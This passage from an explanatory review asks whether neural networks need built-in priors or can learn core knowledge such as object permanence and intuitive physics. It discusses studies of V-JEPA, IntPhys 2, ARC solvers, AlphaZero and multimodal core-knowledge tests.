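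McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 artificial languages. It learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian model that Yang and Piantadosi published in 2022, while an ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths's network took at most five minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model took between one minute and seven days.

The benefit for English was smaller. In a 2023 preprint, McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. With all the data, the starting weights reduced perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. With a much smaller network and one thirty-second of the data, the weights reduced it from 57.4 to 51.2. The network also did better on deeply nested phrases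 such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which fits the prior's use of repetition.

But it is unclear whether the network acquired the prior that McCoy and Griffiths had defined. In the one-weight example, the best starting value would also be 4 if every language needed a weight of 4. The starting value is a convenient place from which to learn the languages, but we can't tell from it which languages were likely.

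Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, used 5,000 languages of varying complexity to test whether networks absorb a preference for simple rules. If they did, practice on mostly simple languages should have helped more than practice on mostly complex ones, but the researchers found no clear difference. They then gave networks practice on just one language, such as the one whose strings contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order. A network that absorbed a prior from this practice should have expected every new language to be the one it had practiced. Instead, the practice helped about as much as practice on all 5,000 languages.

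Goodale and colleagues think the network had learned to count and could then do so in other languages. Practice on languages that require no counting gave little or no benefit. A similar type of network that cannot build a counter also got little or no benefit from practice on any language. The researchers did not look inside the networks for counters, but their explanation fits the results better than a preference for simplicity does.

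*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) adds that a real Bayesian prior keeps affecting a learner throughout training, while starting weights affect only where training begins. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues trained for about 50 more passes, the network's predictions for new strings got worse, most clearly in languages with many possible strings.

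They also questioned the original test, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings. In one language, each string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the original test. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's, while the Bayesian model had found the rule and could continue indefinitely. The network had still learned more than a list of strings, since 38 is well beyond the longest example, but it hadn't learned the exact rule.

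Stopping training early could act as a kind of prior, because a network that trains briefly cannot move far from its initial weights. McCoy and Griffiths cite a theoretical result that supports this interpretation. Well and colleagues reply that the result applies to a much simpler kind of model, and that the method doesn't determine the right time to stop.

The starting weights are still an innate prior in the broad sense, but they are harder to classify as content or mechanism. McCoy and Griffiths specified them as content, a preference for some languages over others. Elman and his colleagues would also count them as innate knowledge, because they are particular connections. But if Goodale and colleagues are right, those connections form a counter, which is a mechanism for discovering a rule.

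## Can a machine learn intuitive physics from video?

ADEPT and PLATO started with objects, and ADEPT also with physics. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, starts with neither. It learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos, without human labels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested whether this training is enough to teach it, for example, that objects persist behind screens (*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025).

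V-JEPA trains on clips of about three seconds, with large regions of each clip hidden. One network, the encoder, turns the visible regions into a representation, which is a long list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses this to predict the representation of the hidden regions. The correct answer comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the whole clip. The encoder and predictor learn together by reducing

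$$\left\| \,p\big(f(V_{\text{visible}})\big)-\bar f(V)_{\text{hidden}} \right\|_1$$

Here $V$ is the clip, $f$ is the encoder, $p$ is the predictor and $\bar f$ is the copy. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Because V-JEPA does not predict pixels, its representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of ripples on a pond.

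To measure surprise, the researchers show the trained model a few frames and have it predict the representation of the next ones. The surprise is the difference between this prediction and the representation of the actual frames. In an invented example, the model predicts (0.9, 0.2) for the moment when a screen drops. If the ball is still there and the actual representation is (0.8, 0.2), the surprise is 0.1. If the ball has gone and the representation is (0.1, 0.3), the surprise is 0.9. The researchers usually average the surprise over each video and, as with ADEPT, count how often the impossible video of a pair scores higher.

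### What V-JEPA learned

The main version of V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which simulates more kinds of event, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses film of real objects. To find out which principles it had learned, Garrido and colleagues compared five training runs of a smaller version with 20 untrained networks:

| Principle | Test | Trained | Untrained |
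|---|---|---|---|
| Objects persist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects move on continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects persist | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Objects fall | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Objects keep moving as they were | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Training did not significantly improve V-JEPA's performance on solidity or collision. The failure on solidity in InfLevel is not very informative, because understanding those videos requires remembering an earlier demonstration, and V-JEPA's memory is too short. But V-JEPA also failed on solidity in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a learner may have to handle objects to learn how they interact.

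V-JEPA did not need many different videos. A version trained on 128 hours of online tutorials, such as cooking lessons, scored over 70% on every principle in IntPhys. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day accumulates 128 waking hours in about two weeks. However, like the other versions, this one trained on the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times.

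The type of video mattered more than the amount. Training only on short clips of people doing things to objects, such as throwing or uncovering them, left the model close to chance. Hiding random patches of the video during training, instead of large blocks, had a smaller effect, lowering the IntPhys score by only about five points.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can acquire intuitive physics through a general learning principle, without hardwired core knowledge. Their results support this for persistence and continuous paths, since the untrained networks were at chance on both, but not for solidity or the effects of contact, which are also part of the core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants.

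### A harder test

Some of the same researchers soon made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses realistic scenes with shadows, textures and sometimes a moving camera. In every event, something goes out of view, either because an object hides it or because the camera turns away.

Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick there and normal without it. A model that always assigned more surprise to a change of course would be right about the pair without the brick and wrong about the pair with it, so it would score 50%.

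| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video model from Nvidia | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot that accepts video | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The models' scores are the best of several runs with different settings, so if anything they overstate the models' ability. V-JEPA's drop from 98% to 54% suggests that what it learned applied only to simple scenes, or that the original test measured something other than an understanding of physics.

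In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, training a V-JEPA model on video of what children see, instead of internet video, did not improve its score on IntPhys 2. The model trained on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months, scored 50%. A pixel-predicting model trained on the same videos scored 53%, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. V-JEPA 2, which had trained on over 1.7 million hours, scored 52% in this comparison.

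Su and her colleagues, who ran the experiment, conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and they suggest adding information about the learner's own movements. But every model scored near chance on IntPhys 2, so the test cannot show which training was better. The model trained on tutorials had learned enough to do well on the original IntPhys, yet this did not show in its IntPhys 2 score. The SAYCam recordings are also only a small sample of what three children saw, as Su and her colleagues acknowledge.

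Most results from 2026 are only slightly better. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.3% for a model that first predicts how a scene will change and then draws the result. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55% to 68% for classifiers trained to read the internal activity of video models. These studies did not test the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so they don't show how well those models would do.

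One method comes close to human performance. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, took four networks trained only on still images and measured how smoothly each one's representation changed from frame to frame. The change tends to be less smooth during impossible events. Each network alone was right 59% to 62% of the time, and a majority vote 77.5%. Using the answer from whichever network gave the strongest signal raised accuracy to 93.3%.

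This is a surprisingly large gain from combining weak predictors. A majority vote of four independent predictors, each right 60% of the time, would be right only about 65% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. The networks' errors must therefore offset one another unusually well. Internò and colleagues describe their measure as a correlate of plausibility and do not claim that the networks represent physics. If they are right, a system can score 93% on IntPhys 2 without any expectation about objects.

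### What prediction error measures

A model's prediction error can also reflect something other than physics. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. The result over the opening looks like knowledge that objects need support, but the error was also higher when the ball landed on the solid platform than when it passed through.

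Hristov and colleagues also set an error threshold above which a video would count as impossible. On new scenes, this threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible. DARPA's evaluators had found the same bias towards calling ordinary events impossible.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested more directly whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of a hidden object. They made pairs of simulated videos that were identical until a moving ball reached a certain point, after which it continued in one video and vanished in the other. They hid the ball's path from that point on, had the model predict the hidden region, and checked which version the prediction resembled more.

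The middle-sized of the three versions the researchers tested at first predicted something closer to the ball in 92% of 60 scenes, but about a quarter of a second later it did so in none. It did better with a stationary ball, at 41% on average, but copying the last visible frame would have scored at least 97%. The result depends partly on the test, because this version kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 seconds when the researchers also hid most of the surroundings, as in its original training.

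The encoder's representation contained the information that the predictor failed to use. After a box closed over a ball, a simple classifier could identify what was inside from the encoder's representation of the box, with at least 91% accuracy for the remaining three and a half seconds. The same kind of classifier, applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box had closed, found the ball in only 2% of scenes.

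After only 3,000 training steps on simulated balls and boxes, the predictor expected the ball to be in the box every time, and its score on the original IntPhys rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training without boxes raised the score just as much, and so did training on scenes where nothing moved. For these models, a higher IntPhys score was therefore not evidence of a better grasp of hidden objects. Xie and Alanwar did not test the earlier V-JEPA, but their result is a reason to be cautious about its 98% score.

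They also found that a choice about mechanism, which parts of the video to hide, affected what a model learned about objects. When they hid the same region throughout each clip of natural video, models learned to predict that a moving ball would keep going for a second or more behind a screen. When they mixed in regions that disappeared partway through a clip, along with some simulated boxes, a model learned to predict that the ball would stay where it was last visible.

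### The Zero-shot World Model

The Zero-shot World Model of Aw and colleagues combines learning from children's video with fixed procedures for using what it learns. It trains on pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It receives the whole first frame but only a random 10% of the second frame, about 102 of its 1,024 small patches, and fills in the rest.

Aw and colleagues call this asymmetric masking. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show what has moved. If one patch shows that a cup's handle has shifted to the right, the model can predict that the rest of the cup has too. In a test on internet videos, these patches removed 90% of the prediction error.

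Once the model is trained, the researchers can ask it questions by changing its input slightly. If $\Psi$ is the trained model, $x$ is its normal input and $x_\delta$ is the changed input, the answer is

$$\text{answer}=\text{aggregate}\big(\text{compare}(\Psi(x),\Psi(x_\delta))\big)$$

To outline a cup, for example, the procedure shifts one patch of the cup, leaves everything else alone, and compares the model's predictions with and without the shift. Suppose the patch moves ten pixels and the model predicts that the rest of the cup will move nine or ten while the table hardly moves. The procedure then keeps only the pixels predicted to move more than some threshold, which gives the shape of the cup. The researchers call this zero-shot because the model was never given an example of an outlined object.

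The procedures build on one another. The simplest follows points from one frame to the next. It also gives depth when applied to two pictures taken from slightly different positions, like the views from a person's two eyes, because nearer points shift more between the views. The procedure for outlining objects uses this point-following procedure to measure which pixels would move.

Aw and colleagues trained one model on 868 hours of BabyView, a collection of head-camera videos from 34 children aged about five months to five years. It did well on four kinds of test:

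| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Following points between frames | Competitive with systems trained on labelled examples for real video, slightly worse for simulated video |
| Judging which of two points is further away | Over 90%, but behind a specialised system that also used two views |
| Outlining objects | Similar to several systems trained on human-drawn outlines, but slightly below the best |
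| Predicting what happens when a hand moves an object | Nearly 100% in almost every category |

A second model trained on only 132 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was between 9 and 30 months old. It did about as well on most tasks, as did versions that went through the videos only once, in chronological order.

To find out which part of the design mattered, the researchers changed the masking and the procedures separately. In one test they hid 45% of both frames, which left the same amount of information but spread it evenly. In another they replaced the procedures with a simpler method that matched similar features in the two frames. Either change made the model worse at following points, judging depth and outlining objects. With even masking, the procedures worked very badly because shifting one patch no longer clearly affected the prediction. With the simpler method,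 the original model was only about as good as other leading models that learn without labels.

The physics test was relatively easy. It covered whether an object holds together, what happens to a stack when a hand moves the top or bottom object, and whether one object pushes another. The model received the hand's final position, and its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the first frame was. A model could pass by moving the right object in roughly the right direction. The test also left out object permanence, because a model that receives only two frames cannot remember an object that went out of view earlier. The Zero-shot World Model is therefore evidence that a machine can learn to pick out objects and predict simple pushes, but not that it can learn that hidden objects persist.

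It does help with the question of whether a learner can get from patches to objects, which Spelke's best-known argument raised. The model started with patches, and 132 hours of one child's video was enough for it to outline objects without labels, although Aw and colleagues had given it the procedure for finding them.

### Are the procedures mechanism or content?

Aw and colleagues call their model a form of "architectural nativism", a term they credit to Elman and colleagues. On this view, a child is born with a small fixed framework of an architecture, a learning rule and procedures for reading out properties such as objects and depth. Everything the child knows about particular scenes comes from experience. Aw and colleagues think the procedures are compact enough to fit in the genome and might correspond to circuits that evolution has hard-wired.

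In one way the procedures are clearly mechanism. They would produce nothing useful if applied to an untrained model, because they contain no information about how cups or hands behave. They would also adapt to a strange environment. If the model were trained in a world where all red things moved together, however far apart, shifting one patch of a red cup should make the model predict that every red thing will move. The procedure would then group them all as a single object. An infant born with Spelke's principle of cohesion would, at least at first, expect each connected body in that world to move separately.

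But the procedures also contain some content. One defines an object as whatever moves together, and another assumes that points which shift more between two views are nearer. Training doesn't change either of these. A purely general learner would have to discover that objects and depth are worth looking for, whereas this model has a built-in way to find each.

The term "architectural" is also doubtful by Elman and colleagues' standards, because they used it for the general layout of a network and classed specific connections as representations. If evolution built a circuit for finding objects by wiring particular cells together, they would have had to call it an innate representation. Aw and colleagues leave open the possibility that children learn the procedures, in which case less would be innate. For now, the model supports a position between the two approaches, in which a learner starts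 with ways to find out a few specific things about the world but doesn't yet know those things.

### From learnable to learned

As with the networks that matched Wood's chicks, a model that learns something from video shows that such experience is enough for some learner, not that infants learned it that way. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. Suppose a researcher thinks that infants would have a 90% chance of expecting hidden objects to persist at five months if the expectation were innate, but only a 10% chance if they had to learn it. Finding the expectation at that age then multiplies the odds of innateness by nine. Suppose a model now learns it from a few months of an infant's visual experience, and the researcher raises the 10% to 60%. The same finding now multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The model has removed most of the evidence for innateness, but what remains still slightly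 favours it. (These numbers are invented.)

Existing models have not gone even that far. The child who supplied the 132 hours of video was at least nine months old, and infants pass the test with the moving rod at four months. A nine-month-old turns to look at interesting objects and picks things up, so the child's existing knowledge of objects may make the recordings easier to learn from. A fairer test would use video from the first four months, blurred to match a young infant's eyesight.

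Failures are just as hard to interpret. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained models on BabyView's pictures and speech, and the models stayed near chance at matching words to what they describe. Children learn words from such experience, so the failure must come from the models or from something the recordings leave out. For the same reason, the poor scores of models trained on SAYCam are weak evidence that infants cannot learn physics by watching.

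The order in which abilities appear is more informative, because a model can predict it. Aw and colleagues measured how much of its training their model needed to reach 80% of its eventual improvement on each task. It needed 5% for depth, 9% for simple physics, 17% for following points and 70% for outlining objects. The model could predict the effects of a push long before it was good at outlining objects, which is not the order Spelke's argument would suggest. Aw and colleagues warn that the order partly reflects how hard each test is, and that nobody has yet given infants and models matching tests.

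Controlled rearing provides another test. The chicks in Wood's first experiment on hidden objects had seen a single object in an otherwise empty room, and they still went to the screen that hid it. Researchers could train a video model only on what those chicks saw before the test. If the model then predicted that the object would remain behind the screen, the chicks' success would no longer be good evidence of an innate expectation about hidden objects.

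## Do large pretrained models weaken the case for built-in priors?

The AI models that most people use learn from far more data than any chick or child experiences. In pretraining, a network learns from a huge, general collection of text and often images before anyone gives it a particular task. This method's success has intensified an argument among engineers over whether they need to design a learner's priors at all.

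### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against built-in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton found the same pattern in several fields over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes theirs by using more computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

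The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods of discovery, above all search and learning. He thought they should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", a list that overlaps heavily with core knowledge. But by his own account, modern vision networks still use convolution, which treats every position in an image alike and so builds in a symmetry. His history is good evidence for replacing detailed knowledge with a few broad assumptions, but weaker evidence for making no assumptions about the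 world.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had taken a similar position in a 2017 debate with Gary Marcus. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) recalls offering a list of ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, an idea of causality, and operations over variables, such as "copy x", which apply one rule to any value. When the moderator pressed him, LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus points out that LeCun's 1989 work on convolution started from the premise that networks need some built-in knowledge of a task to generalise well.

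### What AlphaZero had before its first game

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, seemed to be strong evidence for LeCun's side. DeepMind had described its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. To test that description, Marcus writes the abilities of any learner as

$$\text{cognition}=f(a,r,k,e)$$

where $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate ways of representing things, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and as little $a$ as possible.

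AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. Its programmers supplied the board, the rules, convolution, and a tree search that tries out moves and the replies to them. They also supplied a procedure that treats a Go position as equivalent to its rotations and reflections. AlphaZero did not use this procedure in chess, where rotating the board changes the position because pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind's earlier Atari network, DQN, had neither rules nor tree search. Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go, but he had no test to show this.

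Sutton and Marcus could agree about every part of AlphaZero and still disagree about whether it supports the case for built-in priors, because they classify its tree search differently. Sutton considers search one of the general methods he recommends, since it improves with more computation, while Marcus considers it innate machinery.

Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, defines a nativist system as one that starts with features specific to some domain, and an empiricist system as one that starts with only general features. On this definition, AlphaZero's tree search is mostly empiricist and its knowledge of the rules is nativist. Marcus would object, since he counts anyone who believes "some nontrivial stuff is innate" as a nativist. But that includes nearly everyone in this dispute, even Sutton, so Long's definition is more useful for deciding what to build.

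Philosophers disagree about whether deep learning supports rationalism or empiricism. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) discusses the claim that language models vindicate rationalism because they need built-in biases to work, and replies that this depends on the kind of empiricism in question. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner argues that deep learning's achievements support a moderate empiricism.

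Long also separates two questions that engineers often treat as one. One is whether human-level AI must start with domain-specific structure. Long thinks it clearly need not. Arguments that it must are modelled on the claim that children get too little data to learn what they do without innate help, and an AI system can have far more data than a child. Long adds that evolution counts against nativism here, because it produced minds with innate structure without starting with any. Marcus warns against treating evolution as a form of learning, because he sees it as a way of giving creatures prior knowledge, not as an alternative to it. His point is fair, but it does not show that a human engineer has to build that knowledge in.

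The other question is whether it is more practical to build in the machinery directly or let a system learn or evolve it. Long sees a trade-off and judges that the past decade favours learning.

### Frogs on a log

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, replies to Sutton that games, speech recognition and object classification are closed-ended, unlike common sense. He gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2's continuation put the number of frogs at seventeen. Marcus predicted that AI systems that did not reason with detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2".

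Much larger models trained in broadly the same way stopped making mistakes like this long ago, so the example is no longer persuasive. The prediction is harder to refute, because a large network may have learned an internal model without being given one. If so, Marcus was right that internal models matter, but engineers did not need to write them by hand.

Another of his examples shows more precisely how a learner can fail without a prior. A simple network learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, such as 0010 and 1010. Given 0011, people answer 0011, while the network typically answers 0010. Its last output unit was never trained to output a 1, and what the network learned about copying the other digits doesn't transfer to that unit because each output unit has its own weights.

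An engineer could fix this by building in the rule "copy every digit" or by making the units share weights, as convolution does. Pretraining can also fix it.

### A test that assumes core knowledge

If built-in knowledge can replace experience, it is hard to compare two learners by skill alone. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and training histories, the definition is

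$$\text{intelligence}\sim\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Suppose two programs reach the same skill on the same task. One started with 10 units of relevant information and got 10 more from practice, while the other started with 2 and needed 78 more. The score's denominator is the sum of the two amounts, so if the numerator is 1 for both programs, the first scores 1/20 and the second 1/80. Each unit of built-in information lowers the score as much as a unit from practice, so a programmer gains nothing by writing in the answer.

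In practice nobody can measure priors this precisely, so Chollet recommends comparing only learners that start with similar priors. For comparisons with people, he chose core knowledge as the shared set of priors.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has 1,000 different puzzles, 200 of which he kept private so that developers could not prepare for them. Each puzzle gives about three examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only four kinds of prior:

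- objects, which hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- goals
- numbers up to about ten
- simple geometry, such as symmetry and being inside something.

Here is a simplified, one-row version of a real ARC puzzle, with a number for each colour and 0 for the background:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 2 0 0 5 5 | 0 0 0 5 5 5 |
| Second example | 3 0 0 0 5 5 | 0 0 0 5 5 5 |
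| Test | 5 5 0 0 4 0 | ? |

Most people would see a dot that slides towards a bar, stops when it touches the bar and takes on the bar's colour, so they would answer 5 5 5 0 0 0. To see this, they have to treat the two 5s as one object, assume that the dot next to the bar is the same one that was further away, and expect contact to matter. A learner that saw only six unrelated cells could just as well conclude that the output is always 0 0 0 5 5 5, which fits both examples.

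ARC requires more than core knowledge as Spelke describes it. Some puzzles require exact counting, while newborns cannot tell 4 from 8. Chollet lists as a weakness that ARC may not capture innate human priors correctly. Like the Frostbite players, the adults who solve the puzzles have years of practice, in this case with patterns, pictures and counting. ARC makes the comparison between people and machines fairer by leaving out language and facts about the world, but not completely fair.

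### Where the gains on ARC came from

In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine-learning technique could make progress on ARC. He suggested writing core knowledge into a small programming language and searching for a program that reproduces the examples. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent solver of this type that uses no neural network. It divides each grid into objects and evolves programs that act on them, using 55 kinds of action. For the full version of the sliding puzzle, it found a program with two rules: slide everything except the largest object towards the largest until something blocks it, then turn every object grey.

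Similar hand-built programs dominated the ARC competitions from 2020 to 2022. The first transformers to succeed, in 2023, were trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering. In 2024, when most entrants used neural networks, the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. Other entrants used language models to write possible solutions and then revise the best ones. Two of these entrants, Berman and Pang, also attempted ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original test (now called ARC-AGI-1).

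| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Favole and colleagues: hand-built core knowledge, evolving programs | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Berman: Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes and revises Python programs | 53.6% | – |
| Berman: Grok-4 writes and revises instructions in English | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang: a language model adds to a library of useful programs | 77.1% | 26.0% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 2.5% and more than 25% on ARC-AGI-2 is too large to dismiss, and the better solvers' most obvious addition was a pretrained model.

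It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from bigger models and how much from longer reasoning about each puzzle, because Berman changed both the model and the form of the solutions between his two entries. Smaller comparisons suggest that search matters with or without a language model. The language model Dyachenko used solved two of 60 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles outright, and a genetic search that started from its programs solved four more. Favole and colleagues tested searches that used their hand-built language and had two minutes per puzzle. Random search solved 107 of 400 training puzzles, while evolution guided by detailed feedback solved 184. That feedback also draws on core knowledge, because it compares the number, shape and position of objects as well as individual cells.

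Favole and colleagues' results fit Sutton's pattern well. An earlier version of their solver solved 37% of the test grids in ConceptARC, a set of 160 puzzles that each focus on one or a few concepts, such as counting. They then added operations for the concepts it lacked until it solved 99%. These additions also raised its score on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles from 73 to 110 out of 400, but on ARC-AGI-2 it solved 3 out of 120 both before and after.

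One puzzle that defeats the solver has a colour key in one part of the grid that determines how to colour the rest. ARC-AGI-2 includes puzzles with similar keys. The solver's language has no direct way to express that one thing stands for another, and this idea is not on Spelke's list of what infants start with either.

A richer language also gives a solver more ways to be wrong. When a program with one rule fitted all the examples, the solver also got the test right 95% of the time, compared with 47% for programs with four or more rules. Harder puzzles probably need longer programs, which explains some of the drop, but longer programs can also fit the examples by accident.

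The table leaves out the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, so it does not show the best current scores. It also leaves out ARC-AGI-3, which moves the test to interactive environments. Chollet suggested in 2019 that an interactive test might be better.

Chollet's formula for intelligence counts all the relevant information a learner has received, whether as priors or as experience. A model that has learned from much of the internet may therefore solve more puzzles than a hand-built program and still be the less efficient learner. High scores from pretrained models support Sutton's claim about what works, but they do not show that the models learn as efficiently as people.

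### Testing multimodal models for core knowledge

ARC assumes core knowledge but does not test for it directly. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does, in models that accept pictures or video as well as text. The researchers wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about 12 abilities and gave them to 230 models with 11 different prompts. To test object permanence, for example, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers asked each question several times, reordering the options so that a model could not do well by favouring one position.

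| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the boundary between objects | 86% | 87% | 79% | 81% |
| Continuity | 79% | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| Object permanence | 88% | 53% | 57% | 74% |
| Intuitive physics | 92% | 59% | 75% | 57% |
| Working out what others see | 92% | 43% | 55% | 74% |
| Working out what others want | 82% | 85% | 88% | 35% |
| Using tools | 92% | 97% | 98% | 92% |
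| Average of all 12 abilities | 87% | 69% | 75% | 68% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models do well at abilities that children develop late and badly at those they develop early. This is broadly true of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, although GPT-4o is as good as people at finding boundaries, an early ability. The pattern is an average, however, and some models don't fit it. InternVL3 and several other reasoning models are much better at object permanence, which develops early, than at working out what people want, which develops later.

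The 12 abilities also come from Piaget's stages of development rather than Spelke's six systems. One of them is conservation, the understanding that spreading out a row of coins does not change how many there are. Young children lack this understanding, so a model's low score on conservation is not evidence that it lacks anything infants have.

Larger models did better overall, but size helped significantly less on seven of the nine earlier abilities than on the later ones. Larger models did worse at working out what others see. Training models to reason before answering made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities. A short description of the concept being tested helped most, raising accuracy by more than 6%. The models may therefore have already had some of the knowledge but not used it when it was needed.

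To check for shortcuts, Li and colleagues paired 45 of the questions with altered versions that kept the wording but changed the picture to reverse the right answer. One question shows a bridge that seems to narrow only because its far end is further away. A model that understands the scene should get both versions right, while one that has only learned that bridges in photographs keep the same width would get only the original right.

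Most models beat chance on both versions but fell short of people, and almost none did equally well on both. GPT-4o was among the models that did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions, which is good evidence that some of its success came from familiarity. But with only 45 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would typically score about seven percentage points above or below that by luck, so the results are more reliable for the whole group than for any one model.

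The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. One later model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did better than adults on Treger and Ullman's task of predicting where people and objects will go. Although this is only one task, the result is a reason not to treat the 2025 scores as a limit on what pretraining can achieve.

Even the researchers who report these deficits do not recommend building core knowledge in. Luo, Li and Deng all worked on the earlier study, and *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) considers three explanations for the deficits. Models may lack innate faculties for particular domains. They may have the knowledge but spread it so thinly across the network that they cannot retrieve it, which would explain why a description of the concept helps. Or they may have trouble because they learn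 abstract and basic ideas at the same time, whereas a child masters the basics first.

Luo and colleagues conclude that none of these explanations makes the architecture of language models a barrier. They propose using physics engines to generate huge numbers of variations on classic experiments with children, and training models on them. In one such experiment, a child must pick the photograph that shows the view a doll would have from the other side of three model mountains. The variations would change the doll, the mountains and the question.

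This would put the content of core knowledge into the training data instead of the starting state. It would also make the tests harder to interpret, because a model trained on many versions of the three mountains task may have learned only how to pass that test. For example, Xie and Alanwar's video model improved on a physics test after training on simulated scenes in which nothing moved. Researchers would therefore need to test such models on problems that look nothing like the training scenes.

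### Pretraining as a source of priors

A pretrained model often learns a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If $D$ is the set of examples and $x$ is a new case, its answer is

$$\hat y=f_\theta(x,D)$$

The weights $\theta$ are fixed, so whatever leads the model to draw one conclusion from $D$ rather than another must already be in them. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one of the same design trained from scratch.

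They explain this through meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems, as McCoy and Griffiths had it do with artificial languages. The same network can come to rely on either shape or colour in new problems, depending on which one always determined an object's category in training. Griffiths and colleagues regard ordinary language-model training as a form of meta-learning too, because predicting text well often means picking up a pattern from the preceding passage.

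The problem of copying binary numbers shows how pretraining can supply a prior that engineers once expected to build in. Trained language models contain components called induction heads, which copy material from earlier in the input largely regardless of what it is. They come close to the "operations over variables" on Marcus's list, and no programmer wrote them. Designers contributed something more general, the transformer architecture, which makes copying easier to learn by letting information at one position in a text direct attention to another. Like the counter that Goodale and colleagues think their network learned, induction heads came from training.

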